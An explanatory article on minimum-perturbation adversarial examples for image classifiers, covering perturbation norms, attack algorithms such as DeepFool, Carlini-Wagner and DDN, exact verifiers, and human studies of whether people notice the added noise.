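# Minimum-noise adversarial examples: whether people notice the noise and still recognise the image

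## Adversarial examples and the two questions about human observers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Most research on the subject concerns photographs, and the typical alteration is a faint pattern of noise spread over the whole picture. Many methods for producing this noise search for the smallest amount that will change the model's output. This search is based on the beliefs that people will not notice the noise and that they will still recognise what the picture shows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) states both beliefs in one sentence when it explains the idea, but they are separate claims, since a person can see that a photograph is grainy and still know that it shows a cat.

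### Image classifiers and the discovery of 2013

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture as a list of numbers, computes a score for every label in a fixed set, and outputs the label with the highest score. Each pixel of a colour picture supplies three numbers, for the brightness of its red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255 (many papers rescale this to 0 to 1). Engineers train the classifier by running it on many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal parameters until the right labels tend to score highest.

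Researchers usually test adversarial examples on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people sorted by hand into 1,000 classes. The competition version holds 1.35 million pictures, which researchers usually crop to 224 by 224 pixels (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022, *Hide and Seek*). Researchers also often use two sets of much smaller pictures. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of objects at 32 by 32 pixels, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

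Research on deliberately fooling classifiers predates modern image recognition. NIST dates the earliest known work to 1988, and in 2004 two groups of researchers showed that doctored messages could get past the simple linear models in spam filters. In 2013 two teams independently extended the idea to neural networks. Battista Biggio led one of them. The other, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a label they chose. In their best-known illustration, the network labels every altered picture an ostrich, including one of a school bus. They picked the pictures at random, and the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less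 than two of the 255 brightness steps. Many of the altered pictures also misled other networks, including some trained on different data.

Szegedy and colleagues described the changes as imperceptible and reasoned that such tiny changes do not normally alter what a picture shows. Both claims were their own judgement, which they did not test with observers.

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of why so little noise is enough. A network adds up a very large number of weighted inputs. If each of *n* inputs changes by a small amount ε in the most harmful direction, the sum changes by roughly ε × *n* × the average size of the weights, which can be large even when ε is small. The paper also contains the field's most reproduced picture, a photograph of a panda that the network GoogLeNet labels a gibbon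 once the noise is added. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that this noise is smaller than one brightness step, so an 8-bit image file cannot store it. Nobody could notice it, but this doesn't show whether people would notice the much stronger noise in most later work.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

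The perturbation is the difference between the altered picture and the original, value by value. Researchers sum up its size in a single number, a norm, and three norms dominate:

- The **L0 norm** is the number of pixels changed. (Some authors count colour values instead, so that one pixel can count three times.)
- The **L2 norm** is the Euclidean length of the change: square the change to every value, add up the squares and take the square root.
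- The **L-infinity norm** is the largest change to any one value.

L0, L2 and L-infinity all belong to the family of p-norms. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) defines the p-norm of a perturbation with entries δ₁, δ₂ and so on as (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). When *p* is 2, this is the Euclidean length, or L2. As *p* grows without limit, it approaches the absolute value of the largest entry, or L-infinity. L0, the number of changed entries, is a special case with its own definition. Attacks that keep L0 small tend to alter a few pixels heavily, while attacks that keep L-infinity small alter nearly all pixels slightly.

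The budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest perturbation that an attack may use. A common choice is an L-infinity budget of 8/255, meaning that no value may change by more than 8 of the 255 brightness levels, or about 3% of the range. Suppose an attack uses the whole budget on every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture. The picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so the L2 norm is 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2. The L0 norm, counted in pixels, is 224 × 224 = 50,176, since every pixel changes.

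Turning a black square of 7 by 7 pixels white in the same picture changes only 49 pixels. This change has an L-infinity norm of 1, the highest possible value, and an L2 norm of 12.1. The two changes have almost the same L2 norm, though one is a faint grain over the whole picture and the other is a small white block. L2 norms also can't be compared directly between pictures of different sizes. On a 32 by 32 picture, changing every value by 8 levels gives an L2 norm of only 1.7.

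### The smallest perturbation, or the most damage within a budget

An attacker wants the model to be confidently wrong and the perturbation to be small, but a smaller perturbation usually makes the model less confident in its wrong answer. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks by how they handle this trade-off. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, so the altered image may lie only just inside the wrong class. A fixed-budget attack tries to maximise the model's error within a set limit on the perturbation's size, without trying to stay below that limit. The 2013 ostrich images came from a minimum-norm search, and the panda image came from a fixed-budget method that moves practically every pixel value up or down by the full budget, ε.

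Researchers also report the results of the two approaches in different units. They give the share of pictures on which a fixed-budget attack succeeds at its budget, and the mean or median size of the perturbation that a minimum-norm attack needed. The median is the budget at which half of the attempts succeed.

Most of the altered pictures that researchers have shown to people came from fixed-budget attacks. Liu and colleagues tested ten attacks that alter a picture to mislead a trained model. Six had a fixed budget of 8 brightness levels, while two, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, searched for the smallest perturbation. The mean squared change per value was 59 for the simplest fixed-budget attack, about 5 for DeepFool and 3.7 for Carlini-Wagner. A typical change was therefore 7.7 brightness levels for the simplest fixed-budget attack and 1.9 for Carlini-Wagner. However, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner,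 which keep the L2 norm small, both had a larger L-infinity norm than the fixed-budget attacks, so the smallest perturbation in one norm need not be the smallest in another.

A finding about fixed-budget noise therefore carries over to minimum-norm noise in only one direction. If people miss a pattern at 8 levels, they will presumably miss a weaker version of it, but people who spot it at 8 levels may not spot a perturbation a quarter of that size. The first inference doesn't apply when the minimum is above 8 levels, which can happen with adversarially trained models, which are trained on adversarial examples so that only larger perturbations mislead them.

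### Noticing the noise and recognising the subject

Most papers define adversarial examples formally without mentioning people. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) gives a version in which a picture x′ is an adversarial example for x if D(x, x′) < ε and f(x′) ≠ y, where D is a distance such as a norm, f is the model and y is the true label of the original. The distance limit has to stand in for both beliefs about human observers, that they won't notice the noise and that they will still recognise the image. Borji would replace the limit with the requirement g(x′) = g(x), where g gives the correct label, which human experts might supply. Under that definition, the subject must stay recognisable, but the noise may be plainly visible.

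Elsayed and colleagues also call it a common misunderstanding that adversarial examples are imperceptible by definition. But they too had to assume that a small perturbation cannot change a picture's true class, so they counted an output as wrong if it differed from the clean picture's label.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that which of the two questions matters more depends on the attacker's goal. Their example of an attacker who needs only recognition is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to work, so they put up with odd cropping or a picture re-filmed from a television screen as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues call such a change "content-preserving". They distinguish it from an "indistinguishable"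 change, which a person could not detect even when comparing it with the original, and from a "non-suspicious" input, which only has to look like something real. The standard for going unnoticed is therefore stricter when the observer has the original to compare.

Noticing and recognising can combine in four ways:

| | Subject recognised | Subject not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| **Noise not noticed** | The panda with noise of less than one brightness step | A handwritten 7 that has lost its faint top stroke and passes for an ordinary 1 |
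| **Noise noticed** | A cat under visible noise of up to 32 brightness levels | A handwritten digit under random noise so heavy that it is hardly readable |

The cat comes from an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, who chose 32 levels so that the noise would be visible on the screen but a person with unlimited time could still name the animal. The unreadable digit comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who added random noise to compare it with adversarial noise. The network still labelled 51% of such digits correctly.

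A person can fail to recognise an image's original subject without noticing any change. In the invented case of the 7 that passes for a 1, someone who never saw the original sees a clean 1 and has no reason for suspicion. Borji notes that a change with a small norm, such as removing a few important edges, can greatly alter what people see. Ordinary photographs mostly behave differently. Sen and colleagues observe that people can notice small changes in a normal-sized picture well before they would put it in a different category. Most participants in a survey could therefore spot the noise even if all of them still recognised every image.

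### How experimenters score the answers

To test whether people notice the noise, an experimenter can show them a mix of altered and unaltered pictures and ask whether each one has been altered. The detection rate is the share of altered pictures that people call altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered pictures that they call altered. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because anyone can reach 100% detection by answering "altered" every time.

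Suppose a hypothetical observer looks at 100 altered and 100 unaltered pictures, and calls 80% of the altered ones and 60% of the unaltered ones "altered". The observer then answers "altered" 140 times and is right in 80 of those cases, or 57%. Over all 200 pictures, the observer is right 120 times, or 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The 80% detection rate is high mostly because the observer tends to call any picture altered.

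Psychologists separate this readiness from real sensitivity with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, give the formula d′ = z(H) − z(FA), where H is the detection rate, FA is the false-alarm rate and z converts a proportion into its position on the standard bell curve. Equal rates give a d′ of zero, which means no sensitivity at all. Here is the invented observer next to two others:

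| Observer (invented) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Sharp-eyed | 80% | 10% | 85% | 2.1 |
| Cautious | 30% | 5% | 62.5% | 1.1 |

The cautious observer catches fewer than half as many altered pictures as the suspicious one, and is nonetheless better at telling altered from unaltered.

Caution of that kind is common when people do not expect anything odd. In one of Nartker and colleagues' experiments, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer while an unexpected red line appeared at the edge of the display. Afterwards, 28.6% of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told them there had been a line and asked whether it was on the left or the right, and 63.6% of those who had denied noticing anything chose the correct side. So when people say they noticed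 nothing, that does not prove they saw nothing. Participants told to look for tampering may well make the opposite error and see it where there is none.

The left-or-right question is a forced choice, meaning the participant must pick one of the offered answers. Its advantage is that the chance level, the success rate of pure guessing, is known. It is 50% with two options and 10% with ten. An experimenter can also use a forced choice to test whether people notice the noise, by showing the altered picture and its original together and asking which one was altered. Participants then can't score well just by suspecting every picture.

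The basic measure of recognition is identification accuracy, the share of pictures whose original subject people name correctly. People also misname clean pictures, so accuracy on altered pictures has to be compared with accuracy on clean ones. If people name 90% of clean pictures and 85% of altered ones correctly, the noise has lowered accuracy by five points, not fifteen. Some ImageNet classes are as narrow as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", and Elsayed and colleagues merged some of these into broad ones such as "dog" so that their participants would know them. Accuracy also depends on the answers people can choose from. Someone who can make out only a furry shape will still be right half the time when choosing between cat and dog, but would probably fail if asked to name the animal without a list.

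The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that an observer detects at a stated rate, often half the time. To find it, the experimenter varies the strength of the noise instead of fixing it and counting answers. Sen and colleagues had participants strengthen a perturbation one step at a time and stop when the picture first looked different from the original, which they could look at again to check. These participants were attentive and knew what the original looked like, so someone who saw only the altered picture, once and in passing, would probably need stronger noise to notice anything.

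## How the smallest perturbation is computed

To find the smallest perturbation, an attacker has to solve an optimisation problem. Write x for the picture, y for its correct label, f for the model and δ for the perturbation. The attacker looks for the δ that

minimises ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i.

Here ‖δ‖ₚ is the chosen norm. The first condition is that the model gets the label wrong, and the second keeps every pixel value within the valid range, rescaled to 0–1. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t replaces the first condition with f(x + δ) = t, which takes more noise. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) needed noise with a mean L2 norm of 0.32 to get any wrong label for an ImageNet photograph, 0.96 for a wrong label picked at random, and 2.22 for the hardest of 100 labels.

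Every possible picture is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the model switches from one label to another, so the smallest perturbation is the shortest route from the picture to the boundary. A neural network's boundary is curved, and Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that finding this route is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Practical attacks therefore rely on the gradient, which measures how fast a label's score changes with each pixel value. Computing the gradient directly requires full access to the model.

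### The exact answer for a linear classifier

The smallest perturbation can be computed exactly for a linear classifier because its boundary is flat. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant to get a score, w·x + b. The sign of the score determines which of two labels it picks. The margin m is the score's distance from zero. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and the attacker needs that change to cancel the margin.

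Hölder's inequality gives the cost. It states that |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q × ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Since |w·δ| has to reach m, the norm of the perturbation must be at least m / ‖w‖_q, and a well-chosen δ achieves exactly that. Mathematicians call ‖w‖_q the dual norm of the weights. For L2 the dual norm is again L2, and for L-infinity it is the sum of the absolute weights. (The formula assumes that no pixel value hits the end of its range.)

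Take a classifier with two inputs, weights 3 and 4, and a margin of 1:

- In L2, the dual norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the smallest perturbation has length 1/5 = 0.2. It lowers the inputs by 0.12 and 0.16, and 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.
- In L-infinity, the dual norm is 3 + 4 = 7, so the smallest perturbation lowers both inputs by 1/7, or about 0.143.

The perturbation that is smallest under one norm is slightly larger than necessary under the other. The L-infinity solution has an L2 norm of 0.202, and the L2 solution changes one input by 0.16.

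With only two inputs these changes are large, but a photograph has far more. Suppose a 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, the mean absolute weight is only 0.001, and the margin is again 1. The absolute weights add up to 150.5, so the smallest L-infinity perturbation is 1/150.5 = 0.0066, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness levels. With the same mean weight and margin, the answer depends heavily on the size of the picture:

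| Picture | Number of values | Smallest change per value, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28, grey | 784 | 325 (impossible) |
| 32 by 32, colour | 3,072 | 83 |
| 224 by 224, colour | 150,528 | 1.7 |
| 448 by 448, colour | 602,112 | 0.42 |

Real networks for small pictures have larger weights, so the actual differences are less extreme, but small pictures still need larger perturbations. The L-infinity perturbations that Carlini and Wagner needed to produce any wrong label averaged 33 levels on handwritten digits, 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and about 1 on ImageNet.

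The sign of each change matters as much as the number of inputs. If every weight in the 224 by 224 example is 0.001 in size and the noise moves each value up or down at random, most of the effects cancel. The typical change in the score then grows with the square root of 150,528, which is about 388, instead of with 150,528. Random noise would have to be about 388 times stronger than noise with every sign chosen to reduce the margin in order to overcome the same margin.

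### DeepFool: treating the network as linear, again and again

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied the linear formula to neural networks. Close to any given picture, a network behaves roughly like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient. DeepFool repeats four steps:

1. Compute the score of every label for the current picture, and the gradient of every score.
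2. For each wrong label, divide the gap between its score and the original label's score by the dual norm of the difference between their gradients. This estimates the distance to the boundary with that label.
3. Move the picture to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. Stop if the model's label has changed. Otherwise, start again from the new picture.

The picture often ends up exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool finally enlarges the whole perturbation by 2% to push it across.

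Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured each perturbation's L2 norm as a share of the picture's L2 norm. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19%, compared with 4.7% for the one-step method that produced the panda. The one-step method is designed for L-infinity, so an L2 comparison puts it at a disadvantage. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations were about as small as those from the 2013 search by Szegedy and colleagues, and each took 1.1 seconds to compute instead of more than 50.

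DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Croce and Hein observe that each step starts from the latest image and ignores the distance to the original, and that the search stops at the first wrong label. It may therefore miss a much closer point on the decision boundary.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack: putting a price on failure

Carlini and Wagner took up the approach of the 2013 search, which replaces the condition on the label with a penalty. For a chosen wrong label t, their L2 attack minimises

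‖δ‖₂² + c × g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(highest score of any other label − score of t, 0).

The penalty g is positive when another label scores higher than t. Once t has the highest score, g is zero and only the size of the perturbation counts. The scores are the network's raw outputs, before it converts them to probabilities.

Ordinary optimisation methods can easily take a step that pushes a pixel value outside its valid range of 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner avoided this with a change of variable, writing each altered pixel value as ½(tanh(uᵢ) + 1) and searching over uᵢ. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value stays between 0 and 1 whatever uᵢ is.

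The constant c sets the weight given to getting a wrong label relative to keeping the perturbation small. If c is too low, the search leaves the model's answer unchanged. If it is too high, the first steps move too quickly towards the wrong label and the search ends with a larger perturbation than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that works is usually close to the best. In their tests they used binary search to look for it, trying 20 values of c with 10,000 optimisation steps for each.

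They also compared seven possible penalties. The best gave perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst, which was cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training and the one that earlier attacks used. The gradient of cross-entropy was about half a million times larger at the nearest adversarial example than at the clean picture, so no single value of c suited the whole search.

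Carlini and Wagner judged almost all their digits and all their CIFAR-10 pictures with L2 perturbations visually indistinguishable from the originals. Other researchers later tested this judgement with human viewers. An attacker can make the classifier's error more confident by requiring the target class t to outscore every other class by at least κ. This needs a larger perturbation, so a picture from a "Carlini-Wagner attack" may not have the smallest perturbation that causes the error.

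### Faster attacks that adjust the norm as they go

The search over c makes the Carlini-Wagner attack slow. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best c for handwritten digits ranged from 1/2,048 to 32 depending on the picture. Their attack, DDN, does without c. It treats the direction of the perturbation and its length separately:

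1. Take a step along the gradient to make the model's error worse.
2. If the picture before that step already had a wrong label, reduce the permitted length by 5%. If not, increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the perturbation to exactly that length, and cut off any pixel values outside the valid range.

The picture soon crosses back and forth over the boundary. One increase and one decrease together multiply the perturbation's length by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so each pair of steps shortens it slightly. The attack also shrinks its steps over time and returns the smallest successful perturbation it found.

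For 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the full Carlini-Wagner search took more than 35 hours and reached a mean L2 norm of 0.47. DDN with 100 steps took under ten minutes and reached 0.38, with a success rate of 99.6%. With 300 steps it succeeded on every picture. DeepFool also reached a mean of 0.38, with a success rate of 98.5%. In Carlini and Wagner's own results on the same type of network, however, DeepFool's perturbations were almost three times as large as those from their search (0.91 against 0.32). Differences in code and settings can evidently change which method finds the smaller perturbations.

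Croce and Hein's attack, FAB, corrects DeepFool's main weakness. Like DeepFool, it approximates the boundary as flat, but it then finds the points on that flat surface nearest to the current picture and to the original. It moves to a weighted average of the two, which keeps the search from drifting away from the original. FAB enforces the valid range of pixel values exactly when it computes both points, whereas DeepFool ignores the range and clips out-of-range values afterwards. Whenever the label changes, FAB moves the picture a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues. Finally, it searches the line between the original and the best picture found for a boundary crossing closer to the original.

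Croce and Hein compared attacks by robust accuracy, the share of pictures a model still labels correctly when the attack may use a given budget. A lower figure means the attack found more adversarial examples within the budget. Averaged over six models for digits and CIFAR-10 pictures and five L2 budgets, robust accuracy was 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts, 45.1% under Carlini-Wagner and 56.1% under DeepFool. In one case, robust accuracy was 91 percentage points higher under DeepFool than under the best attack.

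DDN works only for L2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L-infinity with an attack called FMN. Until it finds a first adversarial example, FMN estimates the norm limit with the linear formula, margin divided by dual norm. After that, it lowers the limit by a small percentage after each success and raises it after each failure, and the percentage shrinks over time. Unlike DDN, it doesn't stretch the perturbation to fill the limit, because stretching hampers the search in the other norms. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes a later version that tunes the attack's settings and starts with no limit, so that the first steps can explore freely. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) describes another two-stage attack, which first reaches the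 boundary quickly and then reduces the perturbation while moving along it.

All these attacks minimise a norm. Others minimise a measure of perceived difference instead.

### One-step and projected-gradient attacks

A fixed-budget attack solves an easier problem, since it needs to search only within a known distance of the original. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used for the panda, computes the gradient of the model's error once and takes from it the direction in which to move each pixel value:

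x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient).

For a linear classifier, the best L-infinity perturbation of size ε changes each pixel value by ε in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient. A neural network's gradient changes as the picture changes, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step takes any pixel value outside the permitted range, PGD moves the picture back to the nearest permitted point.

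Neither method minimises the perturbation, but an attacker can search for a minimum by running either one at many budgets and keeping the smallest that works. Carlini and Wagner did this for ImageNet. When any wrong label counted as success, the one-step method needed a mean L-infinity norm of 0.004, no more than their own attack needed. When the target was a random label, the one-step method succeeded on only 2% of attempts, while their attack always succeeded, with a mean norm of 0.006.

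### Changing as few pixels as possible

L0 is harder to minimise because it counts changes regardless of their size. Shrinking a change doesn't lower the count until the change reaches zero, so the norm has no useful gradient. Early attacks therefore chose pixels one after another. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), which also examines how people perceive the results, introduced the saliency-map method. At each step, the method computes how strongly every pair of pixels would raise the target label's score and lower the others, then changes the best pair to the extremes of the brightness range. It stops when the label changes or too many pixels have been altered.

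Comparing all pairs is feasible for small pictures, but a 299 by 299 colour photograph would need about 2³⁶, or 69 billion, comparisons per step. Carlini and Wagner instead started by letting their L2 attack change every pixel. They then found the pixel that contributed least to the wrong label, permanently restored its original value, and repeated this until the attack failed. For a random target label, their method changed an average of 16 pixels in a digit and 13 in a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 56 and 58 for the saliency-map method. On ImageNet, it needed to change 48 pixels when any wrong label would do. They described the altered digits as visibly different from the originals, unlike those from their L2 attack.

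Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, made the count itself smooth, so that an attack could follow its gradient. They replaced the L0 norm with

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.3 adds 0.99 to this sum, almost a full count, while a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. The smooth version alone leaves tiny changes all over the picture, so the attack sets every change below a threshold to zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3, or 76 brightness levels. It rises to remove more changes while the picture fools the model, and falls when the picture does not.

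On an ordinary ImageNet network, σ-zero changed a median of 5 of the 150,528 colour values. It counts red, green and blue separately, so this could be as few as two pixels. The next best attack changed a median of 7 values and took 232 seconds per picture, compared with 1.2 for σ-zero. On four CIFAR-10 models, σ-zero's medians ranged from 11 to 32 values. Each change can be very large, so a low L0 norm gives little reason to expect that people will miss the changes.

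### How close the attacks come to the best known result

People who invent a new attack usually publish tests in which it beats older ones, but they choose the test conditions themselves. With AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under equal conditions, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Each attack could run the model forwards or backwards at most 2,000 times per picture. For attacks with a fixed noise budget, the benchmark searched for the smallest budget that worked.

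The score, called optimality, measures how close an attack comes to an imaginary best attack, which takes the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each picture. To compute it, Cinà and colleagues plotted the model's accuracy against the size of the budget. A stronger attack makes accuracy fall sooner, leaving less area under the curve. An attack scores 100% if its curve matches the best one and 0% if it never succeeds within the range. These are some of the scores on CIFAR-10:

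| Attack | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 98.4% | – | – |
| FMN | 85.3% | 90.8% | – |
| DDN | – | 92.9% | – |
| APGD (a refined version of PGD) | – | 92.9% | 97.5% |
| DeepFool | – | 40.6% | 46.8% |
| One-step gradient method | – | 37.9% | 62.9% |

A dash means that the attack either doesn't cover that norm or wasn't among the five best or five worst. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, but with a search over budgets it does as well as the best minimum-norm attacks. So the two families differ more in how researchers use them than in what they can find.

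An attack's results also depend on its implementation. In L1, APGD scored 90.9% in its original version but 25.6% in a popular software library, which restarted the attack five times and used up its allowance too early. On ImageNet in L2, the original version scored only 36.2%, while another library's version scored 95.9%. Several other implementations crashed. Images made with a weak attack, or with a poor implementation of a good one, show people more noise than the minimum needed to fool the model.

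### Upper bounds, lower bounds and exact minima

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation, because a smaller one may exist. A failed attack doesn't give even that, and a stronger attack might still succeed. When Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network with an L-infinity budget of 8 levels, its robust accuracy was 90.2% under ordinary PGD but 0.3% under FAB. The network's scores were so large that the gradient PGD relied on had shrunk almost to nothing. Scaling the scores down by a factor of a million and choosing a better step size reduced accuracy under PGD to 2.5%.

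A formal verifier treats the network as a set of equations and either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or produces one. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a verifier called Reluplex to find the smallest perturbation to within 0.001. They started with the size of a Carlini-Wagner perturbation as the upper bound and zero as the lower bound, then narrowed the gap by running Reluplex at distances in between.

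The network recognised handwritten digits with 97% accuracy but had only 72 hidden units. Reluplex searched for the smallest perturbation that would turn each of ten digits into each of the nine other labels, and finished 38 of these 90 cases for L-infinity before running out of time. In those 38 cases, the average perturbation was 0.042 from the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.038 at the proven minimum. The attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. In those cases, the attack had usually started in the wrong direction and settled on a local minimum.

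The main obstacle to finding the smallest perturbation is computing time. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that Reluplex could take a few hours to check one example on a network with 300 hidden units and only five input values. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes a verifier that was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding exact L-infinity minima for images of digits. Faster methods prove only a lower bound, a distance within which no adversarial example exists. The same paper found large gaps between the best lower bounds and the true minima, which grew with the depth of the network.

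In 2019, Croce and Hein judged that exact methods took too much computation for large networks with ordinary training. Five years later, AttackBench treated the best possible solution as unknown and estimated it by pooling the results of different attacks. For the photographs in most studies of human observers, "the smallest perturbation" therefore means the smallest one found so far. If a smaller one exists, it may be harder for people to notice.

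### Rounding to whole brightness levels

The optimisation problem treats brightness as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores only whole levels. Saving the picture rounds every value, so any change of less than half a level disappears. In the 448 by 448 example above, the smallest L-infinity perturbation changes every value by 0.42 levels. If the original values are whole numbers, rounding removes the entire perturbation.

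Larger perturbations can also fail, because small rounding errors can push a picture that is barely across the boundary back over it.

When rounding undoes the attack, the attacker can often restore it by making fewer but larger changes. In the 448 by 448 example with weights of equal size, changing 42% of the values by one full level has the same effect on the score as changing all of them by 0.42 levels. The L-infinity norm rises from 0.42 levels to 1, and the L2 norm from 1.3 to 2.0. Carlini and Wagner rounded their pictures and, where this undid the attack, adjusted one pixel value at a time until the label was wrong again. This repair never failed. For an ImageNet network, they could produce any label by changing pixel values by no more than one level.

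Rony and colleagues instead included rounding in every step of DDN, so the attack searches only among images that a file can store. The smallest non-zero perturbation is then a change of one brightness level in one value, which has an L2 norm of 1/255. Rounding also limits how many values a perturbation of a given L2 norm can change. Carlini and Wagner's average L2 norm of 0.32 on ImageNet equals 81.6 brightness levels. Each changed value adds at least 1 to the sum of squares, so a stored perturbation of that size can change at most 81.6², or about 6,700, of the image's 268,203 values.

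An L2 norm of 0.32 corresponds to a typical change of 0.16 levels per value. The pictures in human studies can be much noisier, with a typical change of 1.9 levels in the Carlini-Wagner pictures that Liu and colleagues tested.

### Why adversarially trained models need larger perturbations

Adversarial training adds an attack to ordinary training. For each training picture, the attack looks for a perturbation that misleads the current model, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the model labels the altered picture correctly. Repeating this pushes the decision boundary away from the training pictures.

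For a linear classifier, an L-infinity attack with budget ε reduces the margin by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The smallest L-infinity perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is therefore the margin divided by that sum, so the classifier needs a large margin relative to the sum to keep the right answer under attack.

Rony and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 models with Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and DDN, and kept the smallest perturbation for each picture. One model had no adversarial training, one came from the group of Aleksander Madry, who trained it against PGD, and they trained the third against DDN. The last column spreads the same L2 norm evenly over the picture's 3,072 values:

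| Model | Median L2 norm | Equivalent change per value, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Trained against PGD | 0.58 | 2.7 |
| Trained against DDN | 0.82 | 3.8 |

These figures are upper bounds, so the training might only have made the attacks less effective. Carlini, Katz and colleagues ruled this out for their small digit network. In the 35 cases that Reluplex solved both with and without adversarial training, the proven L-infinity minimum, which no attack can beat, rose on average from 0.039 to 0.165, or from 10 brightness levels to 42. However, the minimum fell in 7 of the 35 cases, by 13% on average.

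Training a model against attacks in one norm doesn't always make it more robust in another. In the σ-zero tests, the median L0 perturbation needed to fool one ImageNet model trained against L-infinity attacks was 3 values, compared with 5 for the ordinary network. Part of the difference may come from pictures that the model mislabelled before any attack, since these need no change.

When the minimum perturbation is larger, people are more likely to notice the noise, and the image may no longer show the same thing. Rony and colleagues judged by eye that the digits perturbed to fool the model without adversarial training still belonged to their original classes. For their adversarially trained model, some digits had turned into others, including a 0 that had become a 6.

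## Surveys of whether people notice the noise

Researchers who publish a new attack often call its noise imperceptible without testing whether people notice it. Liu and colleagues tested this claim for 20 attacks. They altered pictures from six datasets and showed them in questionnaires to computer science students at three institutions. Over six weeks they collected 1,526 responses containing 30,369 judgements. They chose advanced students because they resemble the system administrators who might have to check a dataset for tampering.

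Ten of the attacks mislead a model that has already been trained, like all the attacks described so far. The other ten are backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training pictures or the model so that the model gives a wrong label whenever a picture contains a certain trigger. The trigger may be a small black-and-white square in a corner, a watermark, or a colour filter over the whole picture.

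### Twenty attacks under three viewing conditions

Each questionnaire contained 20 pictures or pairs of pictures, in one of three conditions:

- **Original alongside:** participants saw a clean picture next to a second version and said whether the two looked identical. In a tenth of the pairs they really were identical.
- **Sample pictures:** participants first saw three clean pictures from the same dataset, then judged whether each of 20 others was benign or suspicious.
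- **No reference:** participants made the same judgement without any samples.

| Condition | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original alongside | 75.9% | 5.2% | 85% | 2.3 |
| Sample pictures | 62.2% | 12.5% | 75% | 1.5 |
| No reference | 67.9% | 23.7% | 72% | 1.2 |

The last two columns follow from the first two. "Correct overall" assumes equal numbers of clean and altered pictures, and d′ measures sensitivity.

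Participants who saw each image beside its original took a median of 91 seconds to complete 20 pairs, or less than five seconds per pair.

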